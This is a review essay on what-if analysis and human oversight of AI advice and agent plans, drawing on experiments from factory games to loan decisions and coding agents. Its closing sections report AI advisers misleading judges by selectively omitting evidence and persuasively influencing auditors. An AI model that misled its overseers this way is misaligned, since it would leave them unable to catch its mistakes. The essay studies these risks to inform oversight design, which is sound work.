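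The MBA students in the other 1994 experiment had much clearer evidence, because the decision rule would have cost them a fourteenth of what they spent. Davis and Kottemann showed some of them the rule's running cost as they played. On a three-point scale where lower numbers favored the rule over the what-if tool, students who didn't see the running cost averaged 2.1 and those who did averaged 1.5. Yet the students who saw the running cost did not use the rule any more than the others.

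Telling students that the rule had beaten 90 percent of their peers changed neither their ratings nor their use of it. (Anyone who expects to be in the top tenth can accept that figure and still ignore the rule.)

Davis and Kottemann suggested that the students kept to their own plans because switching to the rule midway was costly. In this factory it can be very costly. For example, a player might have 600 workers when steady orders of 2,500 units need only 441. With the earlier weights for the factory's cost formula, the rule recommends laying off 51 people at once, and the period costs about $188,000. A what-if query about keeping all 600 gives a cost of only about $16,000, because the surplus output goes into stock.

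Following the rule until the factory settles down would cost this player about half a million dollars, more than the $472,525 the students would have spent over the whole game by following it from the start. Following it is still right when many periods remain, because the unsold stock would otherwise keep growing. With only three periods left, however, following the rule costs about $400,000, while keeping all 600 workers costs about $214,000. A student could therefore come to believe in the rule and still be right not to adopt it so late. This doesn't explain why students neglected the rule at the beginning, though they could learn little from the running cost at that point.

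In the 1995 experiment with 157 people, by contrast, Davis and Kottemann got people to follow the rule more by giving them a total that compared their results with the rule's. These people also rated the rule as substantially more useful and made better decisions. The size of the experiments may partly explain the different results. If half of the 52 students in 1994 saw the running cost, that experiment had only about a two in five chance of detecting a medium-sized increase in the use of the rule (half a standard deviation), compared with nearly nine in ten for an experiment with 157 people.

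Davis and Kottemann also tried describing the rule's benefits to people. The description had no significant overall effect on how useful people thought the rule was, but those who received it followed the rule more closely on two measures. It improved the decisions of people who got no feedback and made no significant difference to those who did. The researchers recommended a description mainly for cases where nobody can supply the comparison.

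Such cases are common outside the laboratory, where nobody can rerun the shop owner's year at $10. A computer can rerun the factory game using the rule instead of the player's decisions and total the costs, because customers order the same amount whatever the player does.

### Showing people how often they are right

Sieck and Arkes tried several kinds of feedback in their jury experiments, where people could consult an equation before each judgment. The jurors' answers came from a real survey, so the experimenters could give participants the correct answer for every juror, whatever they had guessed. Giving the correct answers did not fix participants' overconfidence, which suggests that missing outcomes are not the only obstacle to learning.

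In the first experiment, 114 students judged 120 jurors, and half of the students were told the right answer after each judgment. Everyone then judged another 60 jurors without feedback. Among students without the equation, those who had received feedback got 62 percent right in this final round, and those who hadn't got 61 percent. Both groups were about 75 percent confident. Students with the equation got 65 percent right, whether or not they had received feedback. They would have done better to copy the equation every time, since it was right for about 74 percent of new jurors. Those who had received feedback looked at it for only 30 percent of the jurors, compared with 43 percent for those who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

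One reason for the failure may be that even a good method is often wrong. Anyone who followed the equation exactly would have seen about 31 mistakes in the first 120 jurors. Sieck and Arkes cite an earlier suggestion by Arkes and colleagues that people change their approach after a mistake, and so may abandon the best available strategy without knowing it.

After the final round, the students estimated how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation. Those without feedback said 61 percent and those with it said 49 percent. The true figure was about 25 percent for both groups. Feedback made the students less overconfident, but only after they had finished making decisions.

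A second experiment, with 148 paid participants, used feedback meant to be harder to overlook. Everyone had the equation and learned the correct answers in the first round. After every 40 jurors, some people also had to say whether they had been right at least half the time when they disagreed with the equation. Others saw bar graphs of their average confidence next to their percentage of correct answers. Neither treatment made people less overconfident, and the graphs had no clear effect on anything else.

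The repeated question led people to look at the equation for roughly 43 percent of the jurors in the final round, instead of 28 percent. Their probability estimates improved slightly, but they got about the same share of answers right. Sieck and Arkes thought people might have become used to the equation while keeping track of their disagreements with it.

For their third experiment they kept the graph but made people work with it. After 60 jurors, each participant had to enter from memory how confident they had been, how often they had been right, and which way and how far they should adjust their confidence. They could go back to the graph, but the computer would not let them continue until every answer was correct. Only then did they get the equation, for the final round:

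| | No feedback | Graph with questions |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the equation | 48% of jurors | 68% |
| Gave the same answer as the equation | 78% | 87% |
| Answered correctly | 64% | 68% |
| Average confidence | 74% | 74% |

People became less overconfident because their accuracy rose, while their confidence stayed the same. Sieck and Arkes had thought this might happen, because people who look at the equation also see its confidence level, which averaged about 75 percent. To check that the exercise lowers confidence, they tested it on a separate group who did not have the equation. In that group, confidence was 71 percent with the exercise and 75 percent without the exercise, and accuracy hardly differed. The difference in confidence is borderline, because it is significant on a one-sided test but not on the usual two-sided one.

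Even after the exercise, people claimed that 54 percent of their decisions to override the equation had been right, when only about 20 percent had been. Sieck and Arkes thought that raising people's confidence in the equation might be more practical than lowering their confidence in themselves. One way might be to have people write an explanation of why the equation is useful.

One participant said, "I went with intuition, and often used the equation for verification," and still went with gut feeling when the two disagreed. Feedback or guidance has to overcome this habit. What-if analysis suits the habit well because the user decides which results to ask for.

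### Guiding the questions

A designer can also change what the user asks and sees without trying to change the user's confidence. Dos Santos and Bariff (1988), in *A Study of User Interface Aids for Model-Oriented Decision Support Systems*, tested the common belief that people do better with more flexible software. In their experiment, 46 business students used a model to work out a strategy. The system guided some students through changes to the model and let the others decide what to change. Some saw the new results, while others saw how much the results had changed. Students performed significantly better when the system guided them and when they saw how much the results had changed.

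The shop owner's dozen queries about costs suggest why both might help. Here are two of that kind, along with one about sales:

| Query | Profit at $10 | Profit at $11 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | $1,000 | $2,000 | +$1,000 |
| What if the unit cost is $6.50? | $500 | $1,500 | +$1,000 |
| What if the rent goes up by $400? | $600 | $1,600 | +$1,000 |
| What if only 700 people buy at $11? | $1,000 | $500 | −$500 |

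An owner who sees only the profit at $11 gets a different number from each cost query and may feel that each one has tested the price. If the screen shows how much the new price changes the profit, the owner can see that this amount is the same in every cost query. A system that varied every input in turn would also vary the sales volume, an input the owner might never have thought to change.

Guidance can only cover what the designer put in the model. In the factory with rising orders, a system that guided the player efficiently through a one-period model would lead them sooner to the plan that costs $193 now but much more later. Users may also lose the benefit when the guidance is removed, since Barr and Sharda's users seem to have relied on their system more than they learned from it.

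### Designing for calibration

Kasper (1996), in *A Theory of Decision Support System Design for User Calibration*, proposed perfect calibration as the goal of system design. Someone who decides badly and knows it would meet this standard, and that knowledge is still useful because it gives them a reason to look for help or risk less money.

Kasper argued that a system needs three properties to achieve this: expressiveness, visibility and inquirability. Mathiyalakan (2008), in *An Examination of Decision Confidence and Illusion of Control*, describes expressiveness as the tone in which the system presents its side of the dialogue, and visibility as being able to see the system and the problem. Inquirability is how far the designer has built the system for calibration, a definition that nearly restates the goal.

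A later laboratory experiment supported part of the theory. In *A Test of the Theory of DSS Design for User Calibration*, Ashford and Kasper (2003) gave people problems as either text or diagrams. People who saw diagrams were better calibrated when the problems were new, but the format made no difference once the problems became familiar. A diagram might therefore help someone planning a product launch more than someone using the same spreadsheet every month.

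Mathiyalakan tested financial incentives instead. Sixteen students and two bank employees acted as lending officers, making recommendations and then agreeing on loans in small groups. They earned more if they lent well, and they had to pay for each piece of information. Some groups had a what-if tool that projected a borrower's finances after a loan of any size. The tool did not significantly increase profit. On a five-point scale, participants' belief that they could predict defaults fell from 3.47 to 2.97 with the tool and from 3.69 to 3.25 without it.

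Mathiyalakan concluded that rewards and charges had prevented an illusion of control. But everyone in the experiment faced them, so there was no unpaid group for comparison. Ratings fell by about the same amount in both conditions, and the participants also found the task harder than they had expected. Watching borrowers default could have been enough to make them less confident. Motivation also doesn't reliably make people use a better method. Sieck and Arkes cite a 1986 experiment by Arkes and colleagues in which people used a helpful rule less when they had more reason to do well.

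### What each remedy changed

These remedies worked on different things, so a success with one of them may say little about another. A dash in this table means that the experiment offers no useful result:

| Remedy | Belief or confidence | Use of the better method | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers' costs with and without the tool | Hardly changed | – | – |
| Running cost of the factory rule | Moved toward the rule | No increase | – |
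| News that the rule beat 90% of peers | No change | No change | – |
| Total comparing people with the rule | Moved toward the rule | Increased | Improved |
| Description of the rule's benefits | No clear change | Increased | Improved if people got no comparison |
| Correct answer for every juror | No change during the task | No clear change | No change |
| Questions about disagreements with the equation | No change | Looked at it more | Slightly better probability estimates |
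| Graph of confidence and accuracy | No change | No clear change | No change |
| The same kind of graph, with questions from memory | Less overconfident | Increased | Improved |
| System-guided changes to the model | – | – | Improved |
| Diagrams instead of text | Better calibrated on new problems | – | – |

Davis and his coauthors argued that people keep using what-if tools because they believe in them. In these experiments, belief and use did not always change together. Students who saw the running cost thought better of the rule but didn't use it more, while a description made people follow the rule without clearly raising their opinion of it. Making the better method easy to adopt at the start, before switching becomes harder, may therefore improve decisions more than trying to change what people think of it.

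That advice assumes a better method exists. The shop owner has no decision rule or tested equation to switch to, so a guided set of queries and a record of past predictions are the most promising remedies left. The record would have to include how sure the owner was of each prediction. The people who benefited from the graph had 60 judgments to look back on, and an owner who reviews prices once a quarter would need 15 years to collect as many.

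## What happens when people put what-if questions to an AI

When someone asks an AI a what-if question about its own advice, the answer usually comes from the same model as the advice. The factory players could rely on their tool to calculate costs correctly, at least for the period it covered. A person questioning an AI can't be sure its answers are correct, because a model that gives bad advice can also give misleading answers about it.

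Suppose an AI recommends refusing a loan because the applicant has no credit history. A bank clerk asks, "What if the applicant had one?" and learns that the AI would then recommend approval. The answer accurately explains the AI's recommendation, but it doesn't help the clerk judge whether people without a credit history really fail to repay.

### Loan decisions with an AI adviser

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju had 306 people judge ten loan applications. (XAI, or explainable AI, is a group of methods for showing how a model reached its output.) Each application listed eleven facts, such as income, loan amount and credit history. Participants first decided alone whether the applicant was creditworthy, then saw the AI's prediction and could change their answer. The AI correctly judged seven of the ten applicants. In an earlier small trial, people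 without AI advice were right about 60 percent of the time.

One group saw only the prediction. Four other groups could also explore the reasons for it, using a dashboard, one of two scripted chats or a free-form chat run by the language model GPT-4. One of the scripted chats drew attention to the facts the participant had relied on at first.

All four interfaces offered the same five tools. The what-if tool let participants change the applicant's details and see the AI's new prediction. Another tool found the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. The other three showed which facts had counted most in the prediction, how one fact affected predictions in general, and a series of yes-or-no steps leading to the prediction.

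| Group | Correct final decisions | Agreed with the AI | Kept a correct answer against wrong advice | Gave up a wrong answer for correct advice | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62% | 74% | 57% | 35% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 29% | 50% | 34 min |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 89% | 23% | 60% | 52 min |
| Scripted chat about the person's own reasons | 64% | 85% | 26% | 52% | 45 min |
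| Language-model chat | 63% | 89% | 11% | 48% | 62 min |

People with any of the four interfaces agreed with the AI significantly more than people who saw only the prediction. The differences in accuracy were not significant. Chat users took longest, partly because they had to look at two or more kinds of explanation before they could move on.

Copying the AI every time would have got 70 percent of the decisions right, which is better than any group's average, so agreeing with it more often was not a mistake in itself. But people followed more of its bad advice as well as more of its good advice. Because the AI was right about seven loans and wrong about three, the averages for accuracy and agreement are enough to work out how much of each they followed. People who saw only the prediction agreed with about 5.3 of the 7 correct predictions and 2.1 of the 3 wrong ones. With the language-model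 chat, the figures were 6.1 and 2.8. Compared with the prediction-only group, chat users gained about 0.8 of a correct decision from good advice and lost about 0.7 to bad advice.

They went against the AI on only about one loan in ten, and were right about one time in five when they did. Sieck and Arkes's participants had a similar record when they overrode their equation.

All participants judged the same ten loan applications, so the figures on wrong advice depend on just three of them. The language-model chat was a follow-up that He and colleagues had not included in their registered plan. The chat users may have differed from the other groups in ways unrelated to the chat.

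The experiment can't show the what-if tool's separate effect, because everyone who had it also had the other four tools. People with the language-model chat used the what-if tool significantly more than people with the scripted chats, and they were also the worst at keeping a correct answer. But they could also type any question they liked, and some asked the chat whether the applicant was creditworthy. To isolate the what-if tool's effect, an experimenter would have to give some people all five tools and others the same set without it.

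He and colleagues suspected an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how something works better than they do. The results for the language-model chat are consistent with this. When its users listed the three facts that had mattered most to their decisions, their lists matched the model's ranking less closely than the lists from people who used the other interfaces. Yet the chat users rated the explanations about as clear and useful as the others did.

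Other results are harder to explain this way. People who felt they understood the AI better were less likely to keep a correct answer against its wrong advice, as one would expect from an illusion. But the same was true of people whose lists matched the model's ranking well, and they presumably did understand it. (Alternatively, someone who adopts the AI's answer may adopt its reasons too, which would improve the match without any deeper understanding.)

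The interfaces did not make people significantly more confident in their decisions. Confidence generally rose after people saw the AI's advice, but it also rose in the group without explanations.

### Noticing an answer that can't be right

A what-if answer can expose a bad model if the user knows enough about the subject to see that the answer is absurd. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues asked 42 people to predict hourly bike rentals from the weather, season and time of day. The participants had help from a model that the researchers had deliberately trained on too little data, and they had a fair chance of noticing its mistakes. For example, it predicted more rentals in strong winds.

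All participants could see plots of how each factor raised or lowered the prediction. Each plot covers many what-if questions about one factor. To help them read the plots, half the participants had a language-model chat and half had fixed written answers to common questions. They practiced on 16 cases, learning the true number of rentals after each prediction. They then predicted rentals for new cases without feedback, the chat or the written answers.

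Participants' predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model, so they had corrected some of its errors. The chat group was off by 101 and the group with written answers by 98. The two groups also did about equally well on questions about how the model worked and where it went wrong.

The experiment had too few participants to show that the chat made no difference. A 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from the chat group being about 10 rentals more accurate to about 15 less accurate, and participants improved on the model by only 21 rentals. Kruschel and colleagues call their results preliminary and plan a larger study that includes a group with no assistance.

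That group matters because participants might have beaten the model without explanations. They had feedback in the practice round, and most people know that strong winds discourage cycling. The experimenters had also told them that the model was imperfect and had chosen half of the practice cases because the model did badly on them, which is a clearer warning than most users of a real model get.

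Business users can also recognize an absurd prediction in their own field. For *What-if Analysis for Business Users* (2022), Gathani, Liu and colleagues interviewed 22 marketing, sales, product and operations managers, then had them try a prototype with a model of a television maker's sales. Users could ask what would happen if the company changed its prices or advertising, or have the program search for the highest possible sales. The search produced a plan that would supposedly raise sales from $96 million to $549 million, partly by quadrupling television prices. When a user limited the price rise to between 10 and 15 percent, the predicted maximum dropped to $278 million.

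Participants realized that customers wouldn't pay four times as much. One pointed out that a high enough price would reduce demand, and that the model might not capture this without human help. The participants still generally decided that the company should raise its prices. Someone can reject a fourfold increase as absurd and accept a 14 percent increase, even though the predictions for both depend on the same estimate of how price affects sales.

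All 22 participants said that what-if analysis would speed up their decisions, and they described it as a way to become more confident in them. These are self-reports from people who had just tried a prototype that the interviewers had built. There was no comparison group, and nobody measured whether the decisions were good. Participants also worried about what the model left out, including inflation, wars and epidemics. They wanted to know how far to trust a prediction, and some senior managers said junior staff should learn not to follow predictions blindly.

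### Asking a planner "why not?"

Other researchers have studied questions about whole plans. They used planners, which are programs that search for a sequence of actions to meet a set of goals. The goals often conflict, so the user has to give some up.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match clash. If the match is worth 3 points, dinner 2 and shopping 1, the best plan is the match and shopping, for 4 points. The parent might ask why dinner isn't in the plan, or what would happen if they insisted on it. The planner answers both questions using the fact that dinner rules out the match. A "why not" question about a plan is therefore often a what-if query in different words.

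*Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such questions help people find better plans. The study used three planning tasks, with 100 people each: a family's afternoon, a delivery round with limited fuel, and a rover's work on Mars. Participants chose some goals, the planner produced a plan that met them, and participants could then try a different set. They earned more money for plans worth more points. Half could ask why a plan left out a particular goal, or why no plan could meet all the goals they had chosen. The other half had to find the conflicts by trial and error.

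(Participants in an earlier pilot had missed being able to ask why a set of goals was impossible. Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, had run it with six planning researchers, too few to show whether questions improved the plans.)

In the family task, people who could ask questions had significantly better plans throughout the half hour. In the delivery task they pulled ahead after about 15 minutes. In the Mars task they made faster progress at first, but the others caught up and the final difference was not significant.

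These results probably overstate the benefit. The experimenters excluded people who could ask questions but never did, a quarter of the first-time users in that group. They had no way to exclude similar people from the other group. If people who don't ask questions also tend to put in less effort, removing them from only one group would raise its average even if the answers were useless. A fairer test would compare everyone who could ask questions with everyone who could not.

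People rated the questions as equally helpful in all three tasks, at about 6 out of 7, although the Mars task showed no clear benefit.

Some participants wanted to ask questions the system couldn't answer, such as whether one truck could leave a package somewhere for another to collect. That question is about the rules of the planner's model. A user who misunderstands those rules, or doesn't know they leave out a real option, can ask "why not" about every goal and still miss the best plan.

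The 2026 study by Fouilhé and colleagues compared two ways of asking what-if questions. In a harder version of the family task, with 19 goals and 224 conflicts between them, 66 people used a language-model chat and 65 picked questions from menus. The planner worked out the conflicts for both groups, and the language model only translated the questions and answers.

| | Chat | Menus |
|---|---|---|
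| Average plan score (out of 27) | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| People who found a best possible plan | 10 of 66 | 9 of 65 |
| Average time | 13.9 min | 14.0 min |
| Questions asked per person | 11 | 23 |

People rated the chat as significantly more helpful for improving their plans, but the difference in scores was not significant. The data are compatible with the chat raising scores by up to about 1.8 points or lowering them by up to about 1.2. The similar times mean little, because everyone had to stop after 15 minutes. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much either kind of question helped.

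Chat users asked half as many questions as menu users but got more information from the planner. A single question, such as whether any other goals would fit into the current plan, made the system check every remaining goal. On average, a chat user asked 11 questions, which produced about 42 queries to the planner. Chat users who asked more questions also tended to have better plans, but there was no such pattern among menu users. The pattern may have arisen because more able or more motivated people asked more questions.

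In a pilot study, people often struggled to think of questions and asked only a narrow range. Fouilhé and colleagues therefore had the chat suggest some, and participants picked a suggestion 62 percent of the time. The language model correctly interpreted 91 of the 100 questions the researchers checked. They did not check whether it summarized the planner's answers correctly, so a user could have received a wrong answer even when the planner was right.

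Two differences between the tasks might explain why questions improved plans but didn't clearly improve loan decisions. First, the planner's answers were correct within the task. If it reported that dinner ruled out the match, no plan could include both. In the loan experiment, the answers described a model that was wrong about three applicants in ten. Second, participants in the planning tasks could use an answer to build another plan and see its score, whereas the loan judges could only keep or change a yes-or-no decision. The tasks differed in many other ways, so an experiment would have to vary these features one at a time to show which matter.

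### Reviewing a plan from an AI agent

A language-model agent may write a convincing plan and then fail to carry it out. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work with such an agent on six everyday tasks in a simulation. For each task, the agent wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each step into an action. Some people could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and some neither. They all said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct result.

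For the 63 people who could do neither, the results were:

| Task | Agent's plan | Trusted the plan | Result was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency trades | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Check and pay a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

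Between 79 and 94 percent of people trusted each plan, while the share of correct results ranged from 0 to 98 percent. Trusting a flawed plan was sometimes reasonable, since the flawed credit card plan usually worked. The currency plan never worked because it put both trades into a single step, and the agent could carry out only one action per step, so one of the trades didn't happen. The plan for Japan was fine, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, which nobody could have discovered by reading the plan.

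Letting people edit the plans had mixed results. With editing, the currency trades were correct 10 to 13 percent of the time instead of never. But people also made the three correct plans worse, and the success rate for the alarms fell from around 92 percent to around 78 percent. Approving each action raised the success rate for the trip to Japan from 6 to 23 percent among people who couldn't edit the plan, but most people still let the wrong itinerary through.

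People who edited plans were less confident in them, and people who checked each action were less confident in the execution. This is the opposite of what Langer's theory would suggest, since both groups were more actively involved than those who only watched. Looking closely at the steps may have made people more aware of what could go wrong. But being less confident didn't make them better at telling good plans from bad ones.

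The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which was an old model even then, so the error rates are out of date. People's tendency to trust a neat, detailed plan may have changed much less.

Participants in this experiment did not ask the agent what-if questions. One wanted to repeatedly test a plan, observe what happened and revise it. The researchers, He and colleagues, suggested having the agent simulate the whole task first, or showing people the action that each step would lead to. Either would answer the question "What if I approve this plan?" In the currency task, a simulation would have shown one trade where the request called for two. The experiment didn't test whether people would notice the missing trade.

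### How the results compare with the older experiments

Like the managers with a what-if tool in the factory experiments, people with the loan interfaces took much longer without making significantly better decisions. In the Mars task and the comparison of chat with menus, people's ratings were again a poor guide to how much a tool had helped. People's trust in the agent's plans barely depended on whether the plans worked, much as the managers' opinions of their tool had barely depended on their costs.

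Plans were better in the family and delivery tasks, which is closer to the results of the marketing experiments, where a tool that predicted consequences correctly led to better decisions. The new results differ most from the older warnings on confidence. Explanations didn't significantly raise confidence in the loan experiment, and taking part in the agent's work lowered it. Only the managers interviewed by Gathani and colleagues said that a what-if tool would make them more confident, and those interviews are the weakest evidence.

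The biggest apparent difference between the factory and loan studies is in how people treated advice, but in both, learning more about the source of the advice seems to have made people more willing to follow it. The factory students mostly disregarded an excellent decision rule, though people followed it more closely when Davis and Kottemann described its benefits. The loan judges followed an imperfect AI too readily, and agreed with it more when they could explore its reasons. Following the advice more closely helped in the factory, but with the loans it led people to accept more of the AI's mistakes along with more of its good advice.

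## What this predicts for people who approve AI-proposed plans

Companies that use AI agents mostly depend on people to catch the agents' mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 74 percent of which relied primarily on human evaluation. The experiments on factories, loans and planning programs give some idea of what would happen if those people could ask what-if questions before approving a plan, but none compared approvers who could query a plan with approvers who couldn't. The four predictions below are therefore inferences, and some are much safer than others.

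### Approvers will take longer and probably feel surer

It's almost certain that approvers will take longer. The factory managers and the loan judges both did when they had more to explore.

It is less certain that people who approve AI-proposed plans will feel more confident. The managers believed in their tool, but explanations did not significantly raise the loan judges' confidence, and people who edited an agent's plan became less confident in it.

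Experiments with a single AI adviser slightly favor the prediction of greater confidence. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. In some sessions, participants questioned one AI, which argued for or against the claim and was right about half the time. Their accuracy went from 61.4 percent before the conversation to 60.0 percent after. In other sessions, two AIs argued opposite sides, and accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent.

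People's confidence also matched their accuracy poorly after they had questioned the single adviser. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. People scored 0.335 with the single adviser and 0.231 with the debate. They may have been poorly calibrated from the start, but among people with mainstream views on COVID-19 who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose about twice as much with the single adviser as with the debate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) similarly found that judges tended to be overconfident after questioning one human expert and underconfident after hearing two debate.

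Suppose an AI proposes moving a company's stock to a new warehouse. If the new site opens late, the company can stay in the old one for another month. If the landlord refuses to extend the old lease, the company can still move on the planned date. If both happen, the company has nowhere to keep its stock. An approver who asks about each risk separately will get two true, reassuring answers. A plan without this weakness would have produced equally reassuring answers, so the answers are not evidence that this plan lacks it. But the approver will probably feel more confident in the plan after hearing them.

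### They will catch more bad plans only if the answers expose the flaws

This inference has the best support, since what-if tools helped most when they covered the consequences that mattered. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a study in which people judged a simulated robot's route across a building. They could ask for explanations, which gave them the details of the floor map they were missing. Most correctly judged whether the route would work and whether it was the best one.

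What-if analysis is harder when people have to work out what to ask. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise an AI coding agent on six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a flaw that the automatic checks missed, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. In one, the program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, and a test with a canceled charge wouldn't either. A what-if query with a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

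People fixed the hidden flaw in 28 of 71 cases. They fixed two of these in other ways, but most successes went through the following steps:

| Step | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required minimum | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the flaw | 35 |
| Recognized the flaw | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Almost everyone checked something, but many checks were too general to reveal anything, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In 34 of the 43 cases where people missed the flaw, they rated their confidence in the result 4 or 5 out of 5.

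Approvers may also ask about individual parts of a plan. According to *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), people who know the subject well ask why a plan includes a particular action more often than they ask how the whole plan works. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes an experiment in which people watched animated plans and wrote down their questions. For two of the plans, the experimenters told them to ask only about specific decisions or actions, which would itself produce narrow questions.

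An invented example shows how badly narrow questions can fail. A plan depends on 12 assumptions and fails only if one particular pair of them turns out to be wrong together, as with the warehouse. The approver doesn't know which pair it is. Twelve queries that each change one assumption will never reveal the problem. There are 12 × 11 ÷ 2 = 66 possible pairs, so ten different pair queries chosen at random will find the right one 10 times in 66, or 15 percent of the time. Changing more assumptions at once improves the odds:

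| Assumptions changed in each query | Possible queries | Chance that ten different queries reveal the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% |
| 2 | 66 | 15% |
| 3 | 220 | 38% |
| 4 | 495 | 62% |

A query that changes four assumptions tests all six pairs of them at once. If four assumptions failed together in a real plan, though, any trouble could have many causes, and the approver would still have to find out which ones mattered.

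Real approvers also choose questions based on what they have been told. Someone who learns that the company would deal with a late opening by staying in the old warehouse may well ask whether it can stay there. An answer that only predicts "no loss of sales" doesn't prompt that question.

### They will ask for fewer outside checks

Kahai and colleagues found that people who expected more success were less inclined to think further before deciding. If what-if questions make approvers more confident, approvers may also see less need for a second opinion. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers took similar shortcuts. They treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

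This is still the least tested of the four inferences, because none of these experiments measured whether querying a plan changes how often people ask for a review. A second invented example shows why it could matter. An AI proposes 20 bad plans, and the approver accepts 14 of them with or without queries. When the approver accepts a plan but feels unsure, a colleague reviews it and catches half of the bad ones. Suppose queries make the approver surer, so that the share of these 14 plans going to the colleague falls from 40 to 10 percent:

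| | Without queries | With queries |
|---|---|---|
| Bad plans the approver accepts | 14 | 14 |
| Accepted plans the colleague reviews | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| Bad plans the colleague catches | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Bad plans the company carries out | 11.2 | 13.3 |

The approver's own decisions are no worse, but the company carries out about two more bad plans. To make up for the lost reviews, what-if queries would have to cut the bad plans the approver accepts from 14 to about 11.8. An experimenter who recorded only the approver's decisions would conclude that the queries had made no difference.

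The fall from 40 to 10 percent is hypothetical, and the share could also rise, because an approver whose questions turn up something odd might ask for more reviews.

### Experience will correct them slowly

Approvers will probably learn slowly from ordinary experience, because nobody runs the plans they reject, just as the employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. Suppose the AI in the example also proposes 80 good plans, and the approver accepts 72 of them. If we leave out the colleague's reviews, the company carries out 86 plans and 72 succeed, a success rate of 84 percent. Accepting all 100 plans without reading them would have given 80 percent. The approver won't find out that 8 of the 14 rejected plans would have worked.

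Approvers may learn faster if someone shows them everything they missed. Dissanayake and colleagues showed people the results of their first three tasks before they did the last three. The share of hidden flaws they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent, although some of this could have come from practice. Their average confidence on these tasks fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5.

The extra care people take after seeing an agent fail may not last. When a task with a hidden flaw came directly after one where the agent had visibly failed, people fixed 12 of 24 flaws. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the difference may be much smaller than it looks. If the difference is real, an approver who mostly sees good plans will rarely be at their most careful when a bad one arrives.

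### Where the comparison with older tools could fail

The factory players chose the workforce and production levels themselves, whereas an approver only accepts or rejects a plan. If building and adjusting a model makes people overconfident, as the experiment by Kahai and colleagues suggests, approvers may be less prone to it. They also can't use queries to search for a plan that looks cheap this month but proves expensive later, though the AI may already have done that search. An AI that compares 50 plans and submits the best-looking one will often have overestimated that plan's benefits, as with the shop owner's promotions, and the approver won't see the other 49.

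An AI can also answer questions about things that older tools left out, such as a strike or a new competitor. These answers could fill the gaps, but they may be no more than plausible guesses.

Approvers also need to think of the right questions. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (2018) proposed letting users try different actions and compare the resulting plans before approving one. It pointed out that the alternatives are potentially infinite, so the system has to guide the user's questions.

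The AI that answers a person's what-if questions also wrote the plan, so its answers can repeat the plan's mistakes. A spreadsheet can repeat them too, but the AI can also generate arguments for them.

AI systems argue very well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed British policy issues by text with either an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. The AI still shifted opinions 4.6 percentage points more than they did.

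In Hackenburg and colleagues' study of conversations with AIs, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. People could hardly tell when claims were inaccurate. The correlation between the share of false claims and people's sense that their partner had made things up was only 0.05. This suggests that an approver may struggle to notice when an answer is wrong. The researchers list influence over the people who audit AI systems among the dangers, but they didn't test it. They also instructed their AIs to persuade, and an AI answering a what-if question may not have such instructions.

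People in Rahman and colleagues' study could question their AI adviser, and they could distinguish good advice from bad to some extent. They switched to the AI's answer 75 percent of the time when they had been wrong and it argued for the right answer, but also 51 percent of the time when they had been right and it argued for the wrong one.

An adviser can mislead people by leaving things out. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), an AI argued for one of two answers to a question about a story that it had read and the human judge had not. It used quotations that the judge could trust. In 74 percent of the cases where judges chose wrongly after consulting a single AI, they had failed to get the key evidence out of it. The AI quoted passages that supported its answer and avoided those that would have refuted it. When no contrary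 evidence appeared, the judge couldn't tell whether the AI had left it out or there was none.

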